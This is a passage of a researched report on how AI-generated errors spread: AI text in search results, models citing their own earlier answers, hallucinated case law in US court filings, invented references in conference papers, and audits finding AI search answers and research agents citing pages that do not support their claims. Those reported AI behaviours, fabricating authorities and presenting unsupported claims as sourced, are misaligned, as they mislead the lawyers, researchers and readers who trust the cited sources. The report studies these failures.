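Yu and colleagues also tested articles in which the model had replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The AI ranker kept almost all of these out of the top ten. With BM25, the altered articles took 19–24% of the top ten places when they made up half or more of the pages. Even then, correct answers fell only from 68% to 66%, because the answering system rarely cited the altered articles.

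The simulation used one set of questions and no live search engine. Real search engines also use signals these rankers lacked, such as links from other sites. In He and Govindan's data, sites dominated by AI text ranked slightly below other sites on Bing, so the takeover in the simulation may exaggerate what happens in practice.

In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Druck and Smith of Graphite tested what happens when a model finds its own earlier answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system looks up documents and answers from them. Druck and Smith gave a model the real sources that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question and had it answer ten times. They then had the model expand one answer into an article, added the article to the sources and repeated the process.

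Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 79.6% of them, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. In a set of 101 comparison questions, such as who the best streamers are, the share with uniform answers rose from 3% to about 23% after the first self-written article. The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written sources and 7.4% for human-written ones. Most of the gap remained when they compared only articles of similar quality.

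This is another reason not to treat a chatbot's consistency as a sign that it is right. The chatbot may be repeating the same mistake, and it may also be drawing on articles based on its own earlier answers.

Druck and Smith left out factual questions with one correct answer, so they measured a loss of variety rather than a spread of errors. They also don't claim to have shown that this loss is already happening. The conditions for it exist, since a detector classed 42.7% of the sources that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 as at least partly AI-written, though nobody knows how many of those sources began as ChatGPT answers.

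### A court opinion with errors, cited in another case

An American court case shows how an error can enter a source that people trust and then serve as support elsewhere. On 30 June 2025, the federal court in New Jersey published an opinion by Judge Julien Neals that allowed shareholders to continue suing the drug company CorMedix. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists the errors that a lawyer for the company found in it. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases, saying that shareholders had won rulings they had lost. It also attributed several quotations to decisions that did not contain them, including "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive."

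Shareholders were suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, in the same district. According to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*, they cited the CorMedix opinion as further support for letting their case continue. Opposing lawyers pointed out the errors, and the shareholders withdrew the citation. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, published part of the CorMedix lawyer's letter of 22 July, which told Neals about the errors and the dispute in the Outlook case. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

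Neals (2025) wrote to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on the opinion, against the judge's policy. The court had then mistakenly published an early draft before the usual review, which includes checking the citations. Neals didn't specify which errors came from ChatGPT, so it is a likely but not certain source of any particular one.

The Outlook shareholders' lawyers relied on a published federal court opinion, normally a better source than anything a web search would find. Reading it carefully would not have exposed the errors. Someone had to open the older cases it cited, and opposing lawyers with a strong reason to look did so. Without those lawyers, the opinion could have stayed on the record for much longer than three weeks.

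One case can't show how common this is. Invented references in court filings and journal papers could spread in the same way if later authors copy them without looking them up.

### AI-written text can be true

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as its share of AI text rose. An AI model picked out factual claims from the sampled pages, and 50 people recruited online looked them up and judged whether they were true. The researchers compared each month's rate of false claims with its share of AI text. They found no significant link, and the months with more AI text had slightly fewer false claims. Most of the US adults they surveyed believed that more AI text meant more false claims.

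The test was quite weak, though, and could have missed a modest increase in errors. Each person checked claims from five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages across 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. It also compared pages from different months rather than AI-written pages with human-written ones. The fact-checkers relied on web searches, though their instructions told them to use established sources such as government and news sites.

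Even so, there is little reason to assume AI text is worse than what it replaces. Much human writing on the web is wrong or out of date, and fewer than 52% of the real pages in Yu's simulation contained the right answer. Several of the estimates also count AI-edited text, so they include work by people who know their subject and use AI to polish their English.

Even text written by a person may depend on AI. Druck and Smith point out that someone may ask a chatbot for the substance of an article and then write every sentence themselves. Detectors would not flag the article, but it would be worthless as a check on the chatbot's answer.

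Official pages are different because they remain useful for checking even when AI drafts them. If a city uses AI to write its page on parking appeals, the page is still useful because the city sets the appeal deadline. The page is also the city's own statement of its rules, so the city has reason to correct a mistake.

### Which checks still work

The checks that have lost most value are those that rely on agreement between pages or on how a page looks.

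| Check | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Counting pages that agree | Poorly, unless the reader can find out where each author got the claim |
| Judging a site by its age, byline or design | Poorly, given the repurposed addresses and invented authors on Bing |
| Asking the same chatbot again | Poorly, since it may repeat the error or find its own earlier answers |
| Asking a different chatbot | Uncertain, since both may read the same pages |
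| Running a page through an AI detector | Poorly, since it tests who wrote the page and not whether it is true |
| Following a claim back to where it started | Well, but it takes time and the trail may run out |
| Reading the law, judgment, data or notice itself | Well, if it is genuine and current |

An old copy of a page can also help with facts that don't change, but not with something like a parking deadline, which the city may have changed since. If the Internet Archive saved a page before November 2022, its author can't have copied ChatGPT, but may have copied someone else. The date printed on a page is less reliable because publishers can change it.

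Reading the original document works best when one institution decides the answer. A driver who uses the city's website only has to check that the site belongs to the city. Signed content could make that easier.

No single institution decides whether a drug works, and most patients can't assess the trials themselves. They would instead look for a few health sites that agree, with no easy way to tell whether the sites' writers had read the trials or asked a chatbot.

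## Case records from courts and scholarly publishing, where checking is compulsory

People who file court papers or publish research have to check their references. Many are trained to do it, and courts and journals can penalise those who don't. This is also easier than most checking, since a legal or academic database can usually show within minutes whether a cited case or paper exists. Invented references still appear in filings and papers, and in the best-documented cases this happened because nobody looked them up.

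### The duty to verify legal authorities

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs or files a paper, including people without lawyers, to vouch for it. They certify, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports the paper's arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law.

Courts apply an objective standard as of the moment of signing, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explained in a June 2026 order, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. A lawyer who sincerely believed an invented case was real has still broken the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it.

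Some courts now state the duty to check citations explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one southern state's court rules that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This adds little to a lawyer's existing duty, but it may be more useful to people who represent themselves and have never heard of that duty.

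### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began collecting court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025 because there was little data on them. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. Charlotin leaves out mere accusations, except for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation in court filings.

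eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the total at 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December. By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In October, when there were 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them came from the United States, as Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reported. American courts may not be any worse than others, because Charlotin says their records are easier to get. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, as Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported.

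Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that licensed lawyers account for more than 800 of the roughly 2,000 decisions.

The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the judgments, but ChatGPT had written those too, so they were not independent evidence that the cases existed. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

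### Both sides of one lawsuit

The Mississippi case began when Tom Withers, a lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen over unpaid legal fees. In late 2025, the court tried to look up the authorities cited in three filings and could not find six of the cases. Four were in filings from the city's lawyers and two were in a filing from Withers's lawyers. Both sides admitted that the cases came from AI.

Each side had a lawyer from another state, who wrote the filings, and a local lawyer, who also signed them. The city's out-of-state lawyer used an AI tool for research, and Withers's out-of-state lawyer used a drafting program called First Drafts. Neither looked up the cases. The local lawyers did not review the filings and said they didn't know their colleagues were using AI.

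So each filing carried two signatures, but nobody had checked it. A second signature can make checking less likely if each signer assumes the other has done it. The local lawyers' explanation is also irrelevant to their duty, because Rule 11 required them to make a reasonable inquiry whether or not anyone had used AI.

Opposing lawyers are supposed to be another safeguard, and they found the errors in the CorMedix opinion. Here, Withers's lawyers answered a brief that relied on an invented case, and the order mentions no objection from them. All four lawyers learned from the court about the problem in their own filings.

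Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reported. The judge also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe, and the sanctions included fines, according to the legal website FindLaw. The court had already cancelled a trial set for March 2026, so the missed checks delayed the clients' case.

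### A sole source and a late draft

A Florida state appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. The opinion appears to be *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026). According to the law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, the lawyer, who had practised for 40 years, took more than a month to respond. The lawyer then called AI a "supplemental research tool", but the court concluded that it had probably been the main or only one. There was no other research to compare the AI's answers with. The court fined the lawyer $1,500, ordered them to pay the other side's fees for dealing with the brief, and referred them to the Florida Bar, which disciplines lawyers.

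A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief that cited AI-invented authorities, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third, the local lawyer, said the brief had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

| Who should have checked | Where the check failed | Consequence |
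|---|---|---|
| Mississippi: the two lawyers who wrote the filings | They did not look for the cases | Removal from the case and a two-year ban |
| Mississippi: the two local lawyers | They signed without reading | Removal from the case |
| Florida: one lawyer | The lawyer had little or no research apart from AI | $1,500, the other side's fees and a referral to the Bar |
| Delaware: the local lawyer | The brief arrived too late for a proper review | A finding of breach, but no fine |

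The local lawyers in Mississippi and Delaware had similar jobs but got different penalties. Aycock noted that courts in that part of the country have no uniform framework for these sanctions and consider how candid the lawyer was and what the lawyer did to put things right. The Delaware result seems fair for a lawyer who had almost no time. But lawyers who expect leniency when a draft arrives late have less reason to refuse to sign it.

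### Ignorance or carelessness

Many lawyers in these cases said they had not known AI could invent citations, but courts have largely stopped believing them. The Florida court in *Capital Standard* held that such ignorance "defies belief" in a practising lawyer, and noted 497 American cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. In Mississippi, the lawyer who used First Drafts told the court she had not known what a hallucinated case was, and Aycock did not believe her.

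These rulings are weaker evidence of what lawyers know than they seem. Aycock found that the lawyer knew of the risks "or reasonably should have known", which is enough for a sanction but does not establish what she actually knew.

Her later conduct is better evidence, because by then she certainly knew about the risk. In March 2026, two months after the hearing in Mississippi, two documents she filed in a Louisiana bankruptcy court cited nonexistent cases and statutes. She admitted to that court that she had not independently verified documents written by AI.

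Other lawyers failed at the last step of a check, correcting the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. This lawyer headed the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. The lawyer had to pay $2,500, but the court did not sanction the firm. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more.

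These cases suggest that people often know the rule and the risk but don't check. The checking condition cannot easily explain why, because looking up a case takes minutes and a lawyer who cites a fake one can lose thousands of dollars or be removed from the case. A likely reason is that they thought the chance of an error was close to zero. The Mississippi lawyer had used First Drafts for months and in other cases, and may have come to trust it, as Rowe predicted students would. Deadlines probably matter too, as they seem to have in Delaware.

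If this is right, more warnings will not help lawyers much. Heavier penalties may help, and some are now far heavier than the fine in *Mata*. Steptoe reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026. But we can't tell from a handful of known failures how many other lawyers the penalties have made more careful.

### What the duty asks of people without lawyers

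Someone who has never been to court can more believably claim ignorance, and may also lack access to the databases that lawyers use. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records on CourtListener, and lists which mistakes the project's free tools can catch. The table adapts that list.

| Question | How to answer it | What it takes without a subscription |
|---|---|---|
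| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation on CourtListener | A few minutes, free, one citation at a time |
| Does it support the point? | Read the judgment | Often free to read, but it takes time and legal skill |
| Has a later court overturned it? | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case | Usually a paid service; the Free Law Project is building a free one |
| Does the argument help the client? | Ask a lawyer who knows the client and the case | A lawyer's fee |

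Anyone with an internet connection can therefore do the first check, so it seems reasonable to require it of everyone. CourtListener can match a citation against more than 18 million citations, but no collection is complete, so a missing result does not prove that a case is fake. The later checks are much harder for a tenant fighting an eviction. Rule 11 allows some flexibility here, because what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances.

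Courts do penalise people without lawyers. In August 2026, a California appeals court ordered a married couple who had relied on nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotes to pay the other side's legal fees (California Courts Newsroom, *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations*, 2026). Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal has warned that it will watch filings from both lawyers and unrepresented people. In another Florida case, from May 2026, an appeals court told a litigant to have a lawyer appear in the pending cases or face dismissal (Rumberger, *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*). Such an order could end the case for someone who turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer.

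Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit about using AI for legal advice. A minority described checking the advice before they acted, for instance by comparing several AI models or asking other Reddit users. Others may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit about their legal problems are not a random sample. Owens and colleagues point out that a client can rely on a lawyer's advice partly because the lawyer must answer for it, whereas someone with a chatbot's advice has to judge it themselves and bears the loss if it is wrong.

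### Invented references in research papers

Researchers face a similar duty, but fewer people check whether they meet it. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, measured how often invalid references get into print. They collected 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight leading AI and computer security conferences. The papers contained about 2.2 million references.

Their software extracted each reference and searched for its title in academic databases, then on the open web. If no search result had a title at least 90% similar, the software read the reference again in case it had garbled the text, and flagged any reference it still couldn't match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged references by hand. They found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of these 739,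 136 had serious errors in the details and 603 were "ghosts" that nobody could trace.

About one reference in 3,000 was invalid, and 1.07% of papers contained at least one invalid reference. The yearly share of affected papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

AI is a likely cause of the rise, but it can't explain the earlier errors. A security paper from 2022 cited a talk at a conference that never hosted it. A 2025 paper cited "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering", which looks much more like a chatbot's work. At the old rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference. The actual number was about 235, roughly 100 more.

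The true numbers could be much higher. The software compared only titles, so it would accept a made-up reference whose title was close to a real one. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references the software had accepted and found no invalid ones, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%. Across 2.2 million references, that rate would mean more than 16,000 invalid ones.

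Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections, and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Journals and moderators of preprints (papers posted before peer review) caught only a fraction of them.

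### Why authors and reviewers miss them

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers. Of the 94 who gave usable responses, 41.5% said they copy reference data into their papers without checking it. Most respondents get the data from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which can introduce a wrong title or date, but the paper is usually real. More worryingly, 13 of the 75 who use AI said they cite papers it suggests without reading them.

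Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small, and people may well overstate their diligence. Of all respondents, 91.5% thought that authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations. If reviewers rely on authors, and authors rely on the software that supplied the reference, a fake can get through much as one did between the lawyers in Mississippi.

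Reviewers also get little instruction on checking citations. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences on AI and human–computer interaction. Only one, the AI conference ICLR, explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and none explained how to judge whether a source supports the claim attached to it. Reviewers also have more references to check. Papers at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, averaged about 15 references in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

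Conferences could do the first check centrally. The software in Xu's study flagged about one reference for every 22 papers, so a conference that accepts 5,000 papers would have roughly 220 flagged references. People would still have to examine these by hand, because about 70% of those flagged in the study turned out to be real papers or other legitimate sources. Of Xu's respondents, 70.2% strongly supported automatic checks when authors submit a paper.

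Researchers who cite fake papers can face penalties, but nobody has the same reason to pursue them as an opposing lawyer does. Haber notes in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that *PLOS ONE* retracted an article after finding 18 references that it could not verify and that ChatGPT had probably made up. A retraction is serious for the author, but by then other people may have relied on the paper. Among Xu's respondents, 44.4% either look into a suspicious reference privately or ignore it, and neither leads to a penalty or a public correction.

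### How errors gain authority

Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, describes how undetected AI errors spread. A professional puts an AI-generated error into a brief, paper or report. The institution's usual review, designed to catch human mistakes, misses the error because it is well written and correctly formatted. The next person cites the published document instead of the AI system, and after a few rounds of this circular confirmation, the error looks like established knowledge backed by an institution.

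One of Haber's examples is a health report that a White House commission released in May 2025 with fabricated sources, probably written by AI. Officials first called the problem "formatting issues" and later published a revised version. The CorMedix opinion had a further effect, because shareholders in another lawsuit cited it before the judge withdrew it.

Much of the rest of Haber's account is about what could happen, such as an architect's faulty calculation entering industry standards. Haber also argues that hallucinations become more frequent as models improve, citing a news report from May 2025. The more recent court figures don't support this, and Charlotin attributes a fall in cases to better models.

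The GhostCite study documents errors spreading from paper to paper. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a well-known paper on image recognition. Xu and colleagues found the wrong title in the output of the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, so the original mistake may have had nothing to do with AI. The error did little harm, since a reader could still find the real paper.

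Haber's process probably catches invented cases better than real cases cited with the wrong outcome. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, however many documents have cited it, but the same lookup won't reveal that a real case's outcome was misstated. Several of the errors in the CorMedix opinion were misstated outcomes.

### What the counts cannot show

The number of court cases in Charlotin's database depends on several things at once. Let N be the number of filings that people write with AI, p the chance that the AI puts an invented authority in one, d the chance that the filer catches it, and r the chance that a court notices the rest and writes about them. Then

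**recorded cases = N · p · (1 − d) · r**

The number of cases in the database can't show whether people are checking more or less, because it also depends on how often AI makes errors, which is unknown. Suppose, with invented figures, that people prepare 100,000 AI-assisted documents, 2% contain a fake case, filers catch 80% of those before filing, and courts record half of the rest. The database gains 200 cases. If a better model halves the error rate but filers become careless and catch only 60%, the database still gains 200.

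Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. AI use has probably risen over the same period. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. Fewer recorded cases from more AI-assisted filings would mean an improvement, unless courts have become less likely to notice fake citations or to write about them.

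The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. Subtracting the four figures for 2026 from the database's total leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. Some of the difference will be decisions from the last two weeks of that year, and the rest must be late additions. The totals for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

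Charlotin thinks the problem is modest: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." There are good reasons for this view. Courts handle a huge number of filings, checking that a case exists is easy, and most people who use AI may well check. In research, more than 98% of the 2025 conference papers in Xu's study had no detected invalid reference.

A clean document does not prove that its author checked it, though. The author may have found the references without AI, or the AI may have got them right. A fake that nobody noticed also looks the same in these records as a real reference. The records are therefore much better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail.

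### Real sources that do not support the claim

The argument that checking takes little effort applies only to checking whether a source exists. Even when the source is real, a claim is unsupported if the source contradicts it or does not contain it. Such a claim may be true, but the reference gives no reason to believe it. Finding unsupported claims requires reading the source, which makes up most of the burden in the verification-value paradox.

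*Mata*, the earliest well-known case, contained both kinds of error. Charlotin's entry lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law. As models get better at citing real cases, misrepresentation may become the larger problem. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. CourtListener's lookup tool would not flag those citations.

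These errors are also less likely to reach Charlotin's database, because a judge has to read the cited case closely to notice them. Peer reviewers seldom read cited sources that closely. The 12 whom Fang and colleagues interviewed checked only some claims against their sources, and gave this lower priority than judging the rest of the paper.

People made this mistake long before AI. Fang and colleagues give the example of a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who were treated with narcotics and had no history of addiction. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. In 2017, Leung and other medical researchers found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Anyone who looked up the reference would have found that the letter existed, but would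 have had to read it to see the problem.

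## Audits of AI answers that cite their sources

AI systems that cite web pages sometimes cite real pages that don't support their claims. In a large 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages didn't support 11% of claims. Other 2026 audits of AI answers give figures from about 3% to about 60%, partly because the systems differ and the auditors count differently.

### How citation grounding works

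Citation grounding means building an answer from retrieved documents and linking each claim to the passage meant to support it. Done in full, it has four steps:

1. Retrieve. The system turns the question into one or more searches and collects pages or passages.
2. Write. A language model drafts an answer with those passages in its input.
3. Link. The system attaches a link to each claim.
4. Test. A person or another model compares each claim with the linked passage, and removes or flags the claims that fail.

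Products can skip any of these steps. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their developer interfaces. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only half of its requests. For the rest, it gave answers averaging more than 1,300 characters, with no citations.

A citation may also have little to do with where the model got the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

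A link saves the reader the work of finding a source, but the reader still has to read and judge it. Few people open the links, so most rely on the system to have checked its answer against the source correctly.

### The Washington University audit

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis tested how well the overviews match their sources. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. It showed one for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

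The researchers saved each overview, the first page of ordinary results and the text of the cited pages. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into individual factual claims and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited.

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
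| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | The retrieved text does not contain the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims the team counts as unsupported. 4.1% of claims involved a contradiction or conflict, and the retrieved text didn't address another 7.0%. One overview described NASA's Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to its own source the spacecraft would only loop around it. Another listed AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

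Two people checked the AI judge's work. In a sample of 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 claims it had extracted were faulty, but it had missed another 273 facts, about one in six. They also relabelled 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 "unsupported" verdicts. In the other two, the judge had been too lenient.

This is good evidence that the claims it flagged lacked support in the text it had. It is weaker evidence about the claims it passed, because only 20 of almost 83,000 "clear" verdicts were checked. One of the 20 was wrong. If that claim had no support at all, and the same was true of 5% of all "clear" claims, the unsupported share would be about 15%.

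Other problems could make the 11% rate too high. The team didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the links. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also did badly because Google's overviews used live data, and the cited pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them.

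Trending searches are also an unusual sample, and just over half of these were about sport. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used searches meant to represent what people ordinarily type and got an overview for 51.5% of them.

### Good sources and supported claims

Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in the overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several existing ratings of news sites, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and the first-page results 0.65. The scale covered only about 60% of the overviews' links and 52% of the others, and the comparison leaves out the rest.

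On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of results. Links to these sites scored slightly higher than the other cited links, so Google doesn't seem to have been drawing on the worst sites in its index. But someone who scrolls down to the results to see where the answer came from may not find the source there.

Grossman and colleagues found that AI search relied on less credible sources for sensitive queries, including political ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that overviews on health topics favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD over the academic and government sites that rank well in ordinary search. The cited pages scored lower on four of six quality criteria, though the differences were small.

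Citing more credible sources would not necessarily mean better-supported claims. In the Washington University data, the linear correlation between the credibility of the sources and the share of supported claims was about 0.045, so differences in credibility would account for about 0.2% of the variation in support.

This makes sense, because picking a page and reporting it accurately are separate tasks. A model can misreport a Reuters article as easily as a blog post. A well-known name beside a claim is some reason to trust the page, but very little evidence that the claim is on it.

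### From single claims to whole answers

An 11% failure rate sounds fairly low, but most answers contain many claims. If each claim failed independently, the chance that all ten claims in an answer had support would be

**0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31**

About 31% of ten-claim answers would be fully supported. The overviews in the audit averaged about 13 claims, which would lower the figure to 22%.

The actual share was 41.9%. Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length, and short ones have fewer claims that could fail. But the failures also seem to cluster. If they were independent, only about one ten-claim overview in 4,000 would have support for fewer than half its claims. In the audit, 2.7% of overviews, or one in 37, had support for fewer than half. Very short overviews can fall below half more easily, but the median overview had 12 claims.

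Unsupported claims can be expected to cluster within an answer, since its claims often come from the same pages. If the model misreads a page, several sentences may be wrong, and if the auditors' crawler can't read a page, every claim taken from it looks unsupported. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to check the others.

### Unsupported claims can be true

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit that checked separately whether answers were correct and whether the cited sources supported them. Oumi, an AI company, ran the audit for the New York Times, using factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. Of 1,609 overviews from early 2026, 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited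 text did not support.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Either could affect the 91% figure, but neither explains why so many correct answers came with unsupported claims. Oumi's method probably accounts for some of them. Google's links often point to a specific passage on a page, and Oumi checked the claims only against those passages, not the rest of the page.

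Oumi also compared Google's older and newer models on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The sample is small, but it suggests that accuracy can improve without better support from the cited sources.

Agnoli and colleagues found something similar in September 2026, when they put 3,611 health questions to Google and graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete. Those without sources scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with sources. The researchers suggest that the model may answer largely from its training and look for matching links afterwards, though they can't confirm this from their data.

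An unsupported claim takes time to check even if it turns out to be true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written financial research, gives the example of a report that correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that had apparently never existed. A careful reader, not knowing that the figure was right, would have to look for a real source.

### Why the health audit looks so much worse

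The health overviews contained 24,060 statements. About a fifth were factual claims with no citation. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements they could test were supported (95% confidence interval, 45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

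That makes about 43% of cited statements unsupported, four times the rate in the Washington University audit. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder, but difficulty can explain only a little of the gap, because the judge they used found support for 52% of cited statements on their simplest questions and 46% on their most complex ones. The subject doesn't explain it either, since health was the best-supported category in the other audit, at almost 95% of claims, although that audit included only 74 health overviews.

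How the researchers matched claims to sources probably matters more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI research tools, similarly counts a statement as unsupported only if none of the listed sources backs it. The health audit tested each statement against only the pages attached to it. If Google put the right link one sentence too late, the claim could pass Xu and colleagues' test but fail the health audit's. The health audit's test is closer to what a reader experiences, because few people will open eight pages to check one sentence.

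The audits also used different judges. The health audit used a small model called HallOumi, which marked 54% of a test sample of 100 statements as supported, while human coders marked 67%. The 56.7% estimate corrects for this strictness, but its interval is wide because the test sample was small.

### How much depends on the judge

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had several AI systems answer scientific questions with citations, then ran five automatic judges on the same answers to measure how much the results depended on the judge. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient judge to about 18% with the strictest.

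Neither end of the range is accurate. On passages that people had labelled, the strictest judge accepted only 25% of the supported claims, so many of its rejections were mistakes. The most lenient judge accepted 90% of them but rejected only 54% of the unsupported claims. The judges mostly agreed about which citations were fine, but when one judge flagged a citation, another passed it 60–80% of the time. Figures from different audits therefore can't be compared directly unless the audits used the same judge and rules.

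### Research agents

Research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst, and both now have much newer successors.

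More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so a report with a hundred working links may look more thorough than one with five but be less reliable.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring. If a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences without a link of their own, though the model may have meant it to cover only the last one. The judge also gave no credit when it was uncertain about a claim.

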